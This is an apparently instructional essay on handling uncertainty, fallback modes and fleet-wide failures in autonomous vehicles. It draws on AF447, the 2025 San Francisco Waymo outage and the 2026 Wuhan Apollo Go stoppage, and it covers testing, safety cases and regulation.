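The best-known example is the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). According to the French investigators' final report of 2012, the airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.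 All 228 people on board died.

The cockpit screens showed that the autopilot was off and the protection was gone, but did not clearly show why, although the computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed. The stall warning then added to the confusion. The system silenced it when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because it treated the data behind the warning as invalid, and the silence looked like a sign that the stall had ended. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading rose and the warning came back.

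The investigators also cited the crew's control inputs and their lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as factors. Other crews had coped with similar losses of airspeed readings, so a clearer message might not have saved the aircraft. But the accident shows that a list of disconnected functions is little help to someone who has seconds to work out what has happened.

The delivery vehicle has no driver, so it can only call a remote operator. If the operator needs 15 seconds to understand the scene, the vehicle covers 150 metres at full speed before anyone can help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical AI systems, notes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority. A safer handover would follow this order:

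1. The vehicle first enters a mode that it can maintain without help, such as standing at the kerb.
2. It tells the operator the cause, which functions it has lost and which still work. "Lens dirty, people beyond 8 metres may be missing, brakes normal" is more useful than "detector unavailable".
3. The operator confirms the situation, for example by marking the obstacle on a picture, because pressing a button would not prove that they have understood it.
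4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the vehicle stays where it is.

The vehicle should keep its own emergency braking even after a remote operator takes over, since the video link can freeze. For the same reason, it is better for the operator to choose between paths the vehicle has checked than to steer it remotely.

### When stopping is not safe

The minimal risk condition needs as much planning as the other modes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no single response is safe for every machine. If a robot stops at once, it may fall if it was balancing, or drop a load it was carrying. It may need a controlled transition that depends on its task, such as putting the load down before it stops.

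A vehicle that stops in the middle of a lane can be hit by the traffic behind it. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 each minute and help takes 20 minutes to arrive. The total risk is then about 1 in 5,000. If the vehicle could instead reach a parking bay 60 metres ahead at 3 metres a second, it would drive for 20 seconds. At a collision risk of 1 in a million per second, the total risk of driving there is about 1 in 50,000, a tenth of the risk of stopping in the lane. If poor sensing raises the driving risk above 1 in 100,000 per second, stopping in the lane is safer.

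The choice also depends on how much of the road ahead the vehicle had checked before the failure. At 10 metres a second it stops within 15 metres, and a detector with a range of 20 metres has already checked that stretch. The vehicle can therefore brake in its lane even if every camera fails, although someone might still step out in front of it. It cannot drive to a bay 60 metres away without cameras, because most of that route was beyond the detector's range. The planner should calculate an emergency path after every usable camera image and store it where the brakes and steering can use it without the planner.

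### The cost of many modes

More modes let a system keep more of its service, but the work of checking them grows quickly. In the slides for their lift study, *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) object that a relaxation lattice grows exponentially with the number of constraints and needs a response for every point. Two assumptions about the delivery vehicle gave four specifications, and ten would give 1,024. Changes between modes also need checking, and another fault can occur during any of them. There are 12 possible changes among four modes and 56 among eight.

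Shelton and Koopman avoid the list by giving each component a default behaviour for when an optional input is missing. For example, if the lift's dispatcher fails, the drive controller stops at every floor. Passengers travel more slowly but still arrive, and no central program has to detect the failure. Their first simulations covered only some of the combinations, and every valid one they tried delivered all the passengers. A dispatcher that sent wrong floor numbers instead of none would not have triggered the default.

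Defaults can also hide dependencies. arc42 warns that the essential functions may rely on a part that the system switches off, and that a fallback may silently supply old or wrong data. If the delivery vehicle switches off its map service to save computing power, it may no longer be able to locate a parking bay.

Starting with a few modes is therefore sensible. The restricted route is worth having only if the vehicle often operates with u between 1 and 5 per cent. If that happens for only ten minutes a month, the team could remove the mode and let the vehicle park, which would leave six changes between modes to check instead of 12.

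## When many vehicles fall back at once

Suppose the company behind the delivery vehicle runs 1,000 like it in one city. A vehicle that is unsure how to proceed stops and asks a remote operator, who answers within a minute. If each vehicle asks once every five hours on average, about three are stopped at any moment, and other traffic drives around them. If the requests are independent, the chance that 20 or more are stopped at once is about 1 in 2 billion.

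A power cut or a failed data link can raise uncertainty and trigger fallbacks in hundreds of vehicles within minutes, and they all depend on the same operators. A fallback that is sound for one vehicle can then block a city's streets. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, three months later.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog,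 and some cars stood in traffic waiting for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level. A car that asks for confirmation waits until an operator answers, so that it does not enter a junction wrongly. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

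Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so not all of them were due to dark signals.

The stops also affected other services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The hotline was therefore a second shared resource that became overloaded, on a day when dispatchers were already handling 40 per cent more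 emergency calls than usual.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that fewer cars need to send requests. The company told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking should address.

Outside experts disagreed. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the lift study on graceful degradation, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Axios' article that this was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. She called for backup remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Both experts wanted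 extra permit conditions for large fleets.

Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a pause in a live traffic lane should not count as a minimal risk condition. He also suspects that robotaxi companies manage requests poorly when they receive more than they can handle. Pictures from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

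Outsiders cannot easily check how large a surge Waymo could now handle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. But according to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to give the ratio of operators to vehicles in operation or to say when its capacity would increase.

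### How the queue fills up

The delivery fleet shows how a backlog can grow this quickly. Suppose 20 operators each take two minutes per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. If the 1,000 vehicles each send an average of 0.2 requests an hour, the operators receive 200 an hour, a third of what they can handle.

During a power cut, each driving vehicle might ask twice an hour. At first that makes 2,000 requests an hour, far more than the operators can answer. A waiting vehicle asks nothing more, however, so the requests become fewer as the queue grows. If N is the number of vehicles, W the number waiting, r the hourly requests per driving vehicle and c the number of answers an hour, the queue stops growing when

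r × (N − W) = c

and solving for W gives

W = N − c / r

At two requests an hour, W is 1,000 − 600/2 = 700. The operators then keep up with new requests only because 700 vehicles are standing still.

| Requests per driving vehicle an hour | Answers an hour | Vehicles standing | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | A few | A few minutes at most |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 600 | 700 | 70 minutes |
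| 2 | 1,200 | 400 | 20 minutes |

The change is abrupt. Operators can keep up with up to 0.6 requests an hour. Above that rate, the queue grows until it holds a large part of the fleet. At two requests an hour, doubling the staff still leaves 400 vehicles stopped.

Early action matters more. After t hours at the higher rate, the number of standing vehicles is about 700 × (1 − e^(−2t)), which is 107 after five minutes and 275 after 15 minutes. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after its surge began. After the same time, about 590 vehicles in the delivery fleet would be standing. If the power returns when 700 vehicles are waiting and requests fall back to 0.2 an hour, the operators still need another hour and a half to clear the queue.

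San Francisco received most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A slowly clearing backlog would produce that pattern, although general congestion may also explain it. The calculation leaves out vehicles blocking each other, which would make the real queue longer.

### The Wuhan failure

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, were blocking roads. According to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), the police found that nobody was injured and suspected a system failure, but did not identify its cause.

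The number of affected cars, at least 100, comes from a less formal source, a traffic officer speaking in a published video (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

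*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave a more specific explanation in July. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made each car stop where it was. The article also mentions several rear-end collisions and says that the emergency button and telephone in the cars brought no effective help.

This is not an official finding. The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its conclusions, but no official finding seems to have appeared. Baidu had still disclosed neither the cause nor its corrections by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

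If the July report is right, Waymo's cars could request help but had to wait for it, whereas Apollo Go's cars lost their link and all stopped together. In that case, more operators would not have prevented the stops in Wuhan.

Stopping is also more dangerous for a vehicle when many others stop at the same time, because it waits longer for help. For one delivery vehicle standing in its lane, the chance of being hit from behind was 1 in 5,000 over a 20-minute wait. If 100 vehicles stop and the company has ten recovery crews, each of which needs 20 minutes per vehicle, the average wait becomes 110 minutes and each vehicle's risk rises to about 1 in 900. The company should then expect 0.11 collisions across the 100 vehicles.

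China's regulators responded nationally. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a freeze on new permits that kept companies from expanding their fleets or entering more cities, though Reuters could not confirm it. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that some cities gradually resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. Apollo Go returned to parts of outer Wuhan in August. In November it was running road tests there to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

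China is also preparing a mandatory national standard. The draft completed in June permits remote assistance, but the driving system must not depend on it to drive (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). If the link fails, the vehicle must handle the situation itself, for example by making a safe stop. The standard is planned to take effect on 1 July 2027 (S&P Global, *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems*).

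Such a rule will help only if it also covers where the vehicle stops, because a car that loses its link can handle the failure locally and still halt in the middle of an elevated road.

### Designing the fallback for a fleet

The first step is to add fleet hazards to the analysis, such as "more than 20 vehicles are stopped in traffic in one district". A fault tree for that hazard quickly leads to resources that all the vehicles share. Each shared resource is a possible common cause and needs its own planned response.

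| Shared resource | Effect on the fleet if it fails or runs out | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | Vehicles stand at junctions | A limit on how long a vehicle waits |
| Data link | Vehicles cannot ask or report | Stopping places stored in each vehicle |
| Hotline for emergency services | Crews cannot get a vehicle moved | Separate staff, and a way to move the vehicle on the spot |
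| Recovery crews | Vehicles stand for hours | Parking off the road without help |
| Depots | Recalled vehicles have nowhere to go | Parking places across the city |

The case in the last row is plausible. The San Francisco power cut also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m.

Vehicles also need to decide on their own when help is slow. Suppose each delivery vehicle makes two requests an hour, driving for 30 minutes between them, and waits at most two minutes for help. Then no more than about 60 of the 1,000 vehicles are waiting at any time, compared with 700 without the limit. After two minutes, a vehicle can cross as it would at a four-way stop if its own estimates allow it, and otherwise turn away and park.

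Whether crossing alone is acceptable depends on how often operators refuse a confirmation, which the team can look up in its records. With the time limit, nearly 1,300 requests an hour go unanswered. If operators normally refuse 1 in 1,000, the fleet would make about 1.3 unsuitable crossings an hour, each still protected by emergency braking. If they refuse 1 in 10, it would make about 130, and the vehicles should park instead.

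Operators can also give one answer to many vehicles. Suppose the power cut affects 100 junctions, and an operator's confirmation that a light is dark stays valid for half an hour. The fleet then needs 200 answers an hour, which the operators can handle. Waymo's regional marking reduces the number of answers further, because a single entry covers a whole area.

However, a mistake in a shared answer reaches every vehicle, so sharing can itself make many vehicles fail at once. In San Francisco, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so it was safe to share that a light was dark, but not that a vehicle could go. Each vehicle still has to check for crossing traffic and for an officer in the road.

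Finally, the company has to test the surge, because it can learn almost nothing about it from normal operation, even if the delivery fleet runs for years at 0.2 requests an hour and the trouble starts above 0.6. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, and for both tabletop and on-road exercises. A useful exercise would remove several resources at once, just as an earthquake might cut the power and the mobile network while the emergency services are busy. It could also check the hotline, since KQED reports that a California law requires companies from July 2026 to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

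### Carrying on when the vehicle should stop

A company that only tried to avoid stalled vehicles could make them more likely to keep driving when they should stop. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several robotaxis had entered active construction zones. Waymo then halted freeway trips throughout the US and filed two recalls, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

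One Waymo recall concerned vehicles driving into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more vehicles drove into lanes closed off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall earlier that year, for vehicles that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones.

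The other recall followed a collision at a junction. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. The delivery vehicle's hazard analysis describes a similar case, in which steam hides a woman. Waymo had completed an update for this recall's problem on 6 November.

These incidents show why "proceed when in doubt" cannot be a general rule, although nothing suggests that Waymo's changes after the power cut caused them. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a vehicle can cross slowly and brake if another road user moves. On a freeway, a vehicle that enters a closed lane may encounter workers or equipment at high speed. If it detects a possible closure, it should stay in an open lane or leave at the next exit, neither of which requires stopping in traffic.

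A vehicle that does not detect the closure has no uncertainty to act on, so changing the waiting time makes no difference. Sharing a report from the road authority, or from the first vehicle to detect the cones, could keep the rest of the fleet out of the lane. Until that works reliably, the company can remove freeways from the operating domain, as Waymo did when it halted its freeway trips.

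## Testing the design and judging the evidence

Waymo's software update of November 2026 did not stop three more of its cars from driving into closed freeway lanes. Before approving such a change, engineers need to know how much their tests prove. The delivery vehicle's team can start by testing single components, which is cheap, and work up to testing the whole vehicle in traffic.

### Calibration in each condition

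The first test checks whether the stated error rates hold in each operating condition. The National Academies recommend measuring errors and calibration within each scenario, on data that a separate team specifies and collects. If the developers chose the test pictures themselves, they could easily leave out umbrellas again.

Suppose the uncertainty wrapper gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the detector's rate of missing people in daylight rain, and the team tests this on 2,000 new, independent encounters. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the team should expect about 20 misses. It can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent if it counts 12 or fewer misses, or that the rate is above 1 per cent if it counts 29 or more. A count from 13 to 28 supports neither conclusion. If the team passes every detector with fewer than 29 misses, it will accept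 one with a true rate of 1.2 per cent about four times in five.

A pass applies only to the conditions on the team's list and to people like those in the pictures. The detector may also reach correct answers by relying on irrelevant details. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. They suggest mutation tests, in which engineers change backgrounds or other details that should not matter. The delivery vehicle's team could place the same pedestrians in front of different shops and check that the miss rate stays the same.

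### Faults at every interface

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt a message and observe how the rest of the system responds. They derive the faults from the guide words used in the hazard analysis.

| Fault | What the team does to the detector's messages | The vehicle passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Deletes one person from every list | Another sensor triggers the brakes in time |
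| Late | Delays a list by one second | The planner rejects it |
| Frozen | Repeats an old picture with new times | A monitor reports a failure within 0.8 seconds of the last real picture |
| Overconfident | Halves every stated standard deviation | The tracker raises an alarm within a few seconds |

Overconfidence is the hardest of these to detect, because each message looks normal. When the stated standard deviation is half the true one, an interval meant to cover 95 per cent of cases covers only 67 per cent. To test for this, the tracker can subtract the distance it predicted from each new distance, divide the difference by the stated standard deviation and square the result. These squares average 1 if the stated standard deviation is right and 4 if it is half the true one.

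If the tracker adds up 20 squares, which takes two seconds, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 45, it will detect the halved figures 94 per cent of the time, with about one false alarm per 1,000 checks. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the tracker's own prediction error is small. The check fails if the detector places a person 2 metres too far away in every picture, because the wrong distances are consistent with each other.

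If four faults apply to each of the seven fields in the detector's message, the team needs 28 tests to cover them one at a time. Testing every pair of faults in different fields adds 336 more. Passing all of these tests shows that the vehicle responds correctly to the injected faults, but not how often such faults occur or whether real faults will look like them.

### Simulation in a closed loop

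The easiest way to test a new planner is to replay recorded drives and look at its commands. But the recorded vehicle does not follow those commands, so every image shows the view from the original path. Suppose the new planner steers 2 centimetres too far left between one image and the next. In replay, the error never exceeds 2 centimetres, because each new image resets the vehicle to its recorded position. In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle moves as the planner commands, so at ten images a second it is 60 centimetres off its line after three seconds unless something corrects it.

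Replay can exaggerate danger too. A recorded cyclist does not brake for a vehicle that now takes a different line.

Closed-loop simulation needs artificial pictures, and the detector may make different mistakes on them than on real ones. The team can check this by rebuilding real drives in the simulator and comparing the miss rates. If the detector misses 30 per cent of people under umbrellas in the real drives but only 3 per cent in the simulator, simulated wet evenings are poor evidence of how the system will perform on real ones, however many the team runs. Regulators have not settled how to judge such evidence. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that a UN workshop on virtual testing left open how to grade a simulation's credibility and how to treat uncertainties and safety margins.

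### Forced entry into each mode

The delivery vehicle has four modes and 12 possible changes between them, some of which will rarely happen in ordinary driving. On a closed track, the team can force each change by covering a lens, cutting the data link or feeding in a false value of u, the wrapper's limit on the chance of a miss. The team checks whether each change meets its deadline and whether the vehicle still depends on a function it has just lost. Some runs should include a second fault halfway through, such as a leaking brake circuit on the way to a parking bay.

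If a change of mode succeeds 59 times in a row, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time. Testing all 12 changes this way takes 708 trials. Showing with the same confidence that each change fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes 299 successes in a row per change, or 3,588 trials in total. The trials also have to vary in speed, slope and road surface, as real cases do.

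These tests cannot show that the vehicle will change mode when it needs to, because the team triggers the change. Tests of the monitors and the uncertainty estimates have to provide that evidence.

### Monitoring in service

Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as extending testing into operation. Monitors can track changes in the inputs and also changes in the mix of outputs, called label drift. If the detector usually lists 40 people on a certain street and one week lists 25, the street may be quieter or the detector may be missing people.

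The vehicle's software can check some of these cases itself. Suppose the detector first reports a woman when she is 9 metres away. The software can go back through the stored pictures and count those in which she was visible but missing from the detector's list. The team can then compare the count of late detections for each condition with the wrapper's limits. The count leaves out anyone the vehicle never detected, so a low count is weaker evidence of reliable detection than it seems.

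The National Academies want monitoring to feed what they call an outer loop, in which engineers detect and describe new kinds of object, collect data on them, and retrain and extend the system. After retraining, the team has to repeat the earlier tests.

### Three million hours without a failure

The company could instead try to prove safety simply by driving. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below one in a million, the fleet must drive long enough that a failure-free record would have only a 5 per cent chance if λ were exactly one in a million:

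e^(−T / 1,000,000) = 0.05

T = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 million hours

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day needs 300 days to complete the required 3 million hours. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours, and if two occur, to 6.3 million.

A software change can reset the count of hours. If the company updates its vehicles every month, each version collects only about 300,000 hours, enough to support a rate of one in 100,000 hours. That is ten times the rate the error budget allows for collisions that begin with a miss.

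The company may argue, sometimes correctly, that the older hours still count. A new colour for the delivery screen, for example, does not affect braking. But a retrained detector might find more people under umbrellas and fewer in wheelchairs. Running both versions on the same recorded encounters and inspecting every difference would show whether the new one performs worse in any of them.

The driving conditions matter as well as the number of hours, since three million hours in a dry town provide little evidence about fog. The company also cannot collect the hours it needs before it puts the vehicles on the road, so it must base its first decision to release them on something else.

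### The safety case

That basis is usually a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the US organisation UL, as a good example of a tool for developing safety cases.

One branch of the delivery vehicle's safety case could support the claim "the planner receives dependable uncertainty estimates". The team first has to define "dependable". It could mean that the true error rate in every listed condition is no higher than the stated rate, and that the planner treats any late or invalid estimate as unknown.

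| Smaller claim | Evidence | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's stated limits hold | Counts of misses in each condition | Were the cases independent, and who chose the conditions? |
| The tracker combines errors correctly | Position and speed errors measured together | Do the recordings include dusk, rain and crowds? |
| Messages arrive intact and on time | Fault injection | Which real faults differ from the injected ones? |
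| A monitor detects when the limits stop applying | Tests with fog, glare and dirt | Can the same fault disable the monitor and the detector? |
| The estimates remain valid after an update | Recalibration for each version | Who may decide that a change is too small to test? |

Whether the test cases are independent can greatly change the result. The limit of about 1 per cent in daylight rain came from 3 misses in 1,000 cases. Suppose the assessor finds that those cases were ten photographs of each of 100 people, and that all three misses were of the same man. If the team counts people instead of photographs, it has 1 miss in 100, and the 99 per cent upper limit rises to about 6.5 per cent, which is high enough that the vehicle has to park.

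An assessor also has to check whether the five smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. All five could be true and the larger claim still false. The table above, for example, includes no test of the intervals from the motion predictor, which sits between the tracker and the planner.

The people who write safety cases want approval, which is a weakness, so it helps to agree in advance on what would make the team withdraw a claim, such as 29 misses in the next 2,000 rainy encounters. A case with only technical claims is also incomplete. *Closing the gaps*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues that technical measures alone cannot make the remaining risk of automated driving tolerable. It adds human factors, safety management, operating procedures and regulation. For the delivery vehicle, one operating procedure is cleaning the lenses.

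### What standards and regulators require

The table compares the main documents on uncertainty, monitoring and fallback.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Uncertainty | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Find triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Look for new triggering conditions in operation | Restrict the function or hand it over at its limits |
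| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Provide evidence about the AI component's remaining errors | Turn weaknesses found in operation into new requirements | Contain the component's errors through the design around it |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Justify the treatment of uncertainty in the safety case | Track safety indicators after release | Argue that degraded operation is safe |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, guidance only | Evaluate the component statistically | Watch for drift | Supervise the AI component or switch to another function |
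| EASA guidance | Proposed | One example system outputs uncertainty and validity flags | Explain how to detect drift and loss of performance | Give people a workable way to override and recover |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026, one of two texts not yet in force | No numerical limit | Report serious occurrences | Reach a "mitigated risk condition" |

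The first three are voluntary standards unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety across industries. It is a technical report, so nobody can certify a product against it. Critical Systems Labs, a consultancy, calls ISO/PAS 8800 a significant step forward and suggests other industries could use it as an interim measure.

Aviation has no finished standard for learned components. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European working group on AI, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. SAE International will publish the same text as ARP6983. The date has slipped from June 2026, the target given in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

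EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has developed its own guidance in a series of concept papers. One of their examples is a camera system that guides pilots to a runway. According to the trade publication AIN (2024), the system outputs uncertainty and validity flags with the aircraft's position, much like the interfaces described earlier. The latest issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to operations where the human is remote or absent. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

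Any assessor could use the questions that EASA (2026) suggests for discussions with applicants, such as whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which is also the lesson of Air France flight 447.

The UN rules apply most directly to the delivery vehicle. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The Global Technical Regulation has effect only in countries that put it into their own law, while Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of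 Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notification.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case and record safety-related data. The driving requirements are qualitative (for example, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision"), and the text contains no numerical performance limits. A manufacturer that states a 1 per cent chance of a miss would therefore have to defend that figure in its safety case, with no required level of calibration to meet.

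After approval, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The fallback rule distinguishes systems that rely on a person from those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says that if the person does not respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. Draft guidance clarifies this term and sets thresholds for reporting but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

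GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This approach suits systems whose errors nobody can list in advance, since a manufacturer could tune a vehicle to a fixed set of tests. But it also means that two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and much depends on how well their assessors understand statistics. The rules will probably change with experience. GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

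### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies are more specific about uncertainty than the UN rules. They find that learned components must provide calibrated representations of their uncertainty so that the system can decide how to act on it. Calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data must match as closely as possible what the system will encounter after deployment.

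The system should then hedge against the uncertainty or reduce it, for example by slowing down for a better look. Target error rates should also be lower in scenarios where a mistake would do more harm.

The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. These components depend on statistical assumptions that give little weight to rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. The National Academies want engineers to redesign the components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain.

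Such a redesign would help the delivery vehicle, but the vehicle would still need its other layers because some errors come from what the sensors cannot observe. The component that checks whether the vehicle is inside its operating domain can also be wrong. If that component uses a learned model to recognise fog, the team has to count the model's errors like any others.

Deliberate attacks are also a problem for calibration, because a calibrated error rate does not hold for pictures that attackers have manipulated. According to the National Academies, models reach little more than 70 per cent accuracy on such pictures in a well-established benchmark.

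### Can a learned probability count as safety evidence?

Engineers disagree about whether a probability from a learned component belongs in a safety case. Leveson and Thomas reject failure probabilities for any software, and Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards keep unverifiable AI outputs out of the safety layer. One reason for caution is that a network computes its confidence score from the same learned parameters as its answer, so if the training images contained too few umbrellas, both may be wrong. Another is that, as the National Academies point out, nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar inputs used in tests resemble those the system will meet in use.

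Supporters can reply that aviation already accepts statistical bounds. For example, pilots on an approach rely on a protection level that the satellite navigation receiver computes from assumed error distributions. Supporters can also argue that if the safety case leaves uncertainty out, the detector's output is still uncertain, but the planner has to act on it and would treat it as certain.

Separating the number from the evidence for it resolves much of the disagreement. A record of 3 misses in 1,000 independent encounters in rain is evidence, unlike a raw score, and the wrapper's limit can be calculated from it with ordinary statistics. The remaining dispute is over whether the next thousand encounters will be like the last, which cannot be settled by calibration.

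The strength of the evidence required should depend on how the estimate is used. If a high estimate of doubt only makes the delivery vehicle slow down gently, a mistake mostly causes delay, so weak evidence may be enough. This doesn't apply to hard braking, which can endanger the traffic behind. If a low estimate allows the vehicle to drive at full speed, a mistake can kill someone. The delivery vehicle's table of modes allows full speed when u is low, so the estimate is part of the safety argument and needs the full 4,600 encounters without a miss as evidence.

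A stricter team could base the speed limit on verified components alone and let learned estimates lower the limit but never raise it. The lidar detector makes that possible for parked cars and fallen trees, but not for a child who may run into the road. For that risk, the team can make the vehicle drive slowly enough to stop in time whatever the child does, keep the vehicle off the street, or rely on a learned estimate whose errors the team has counted.
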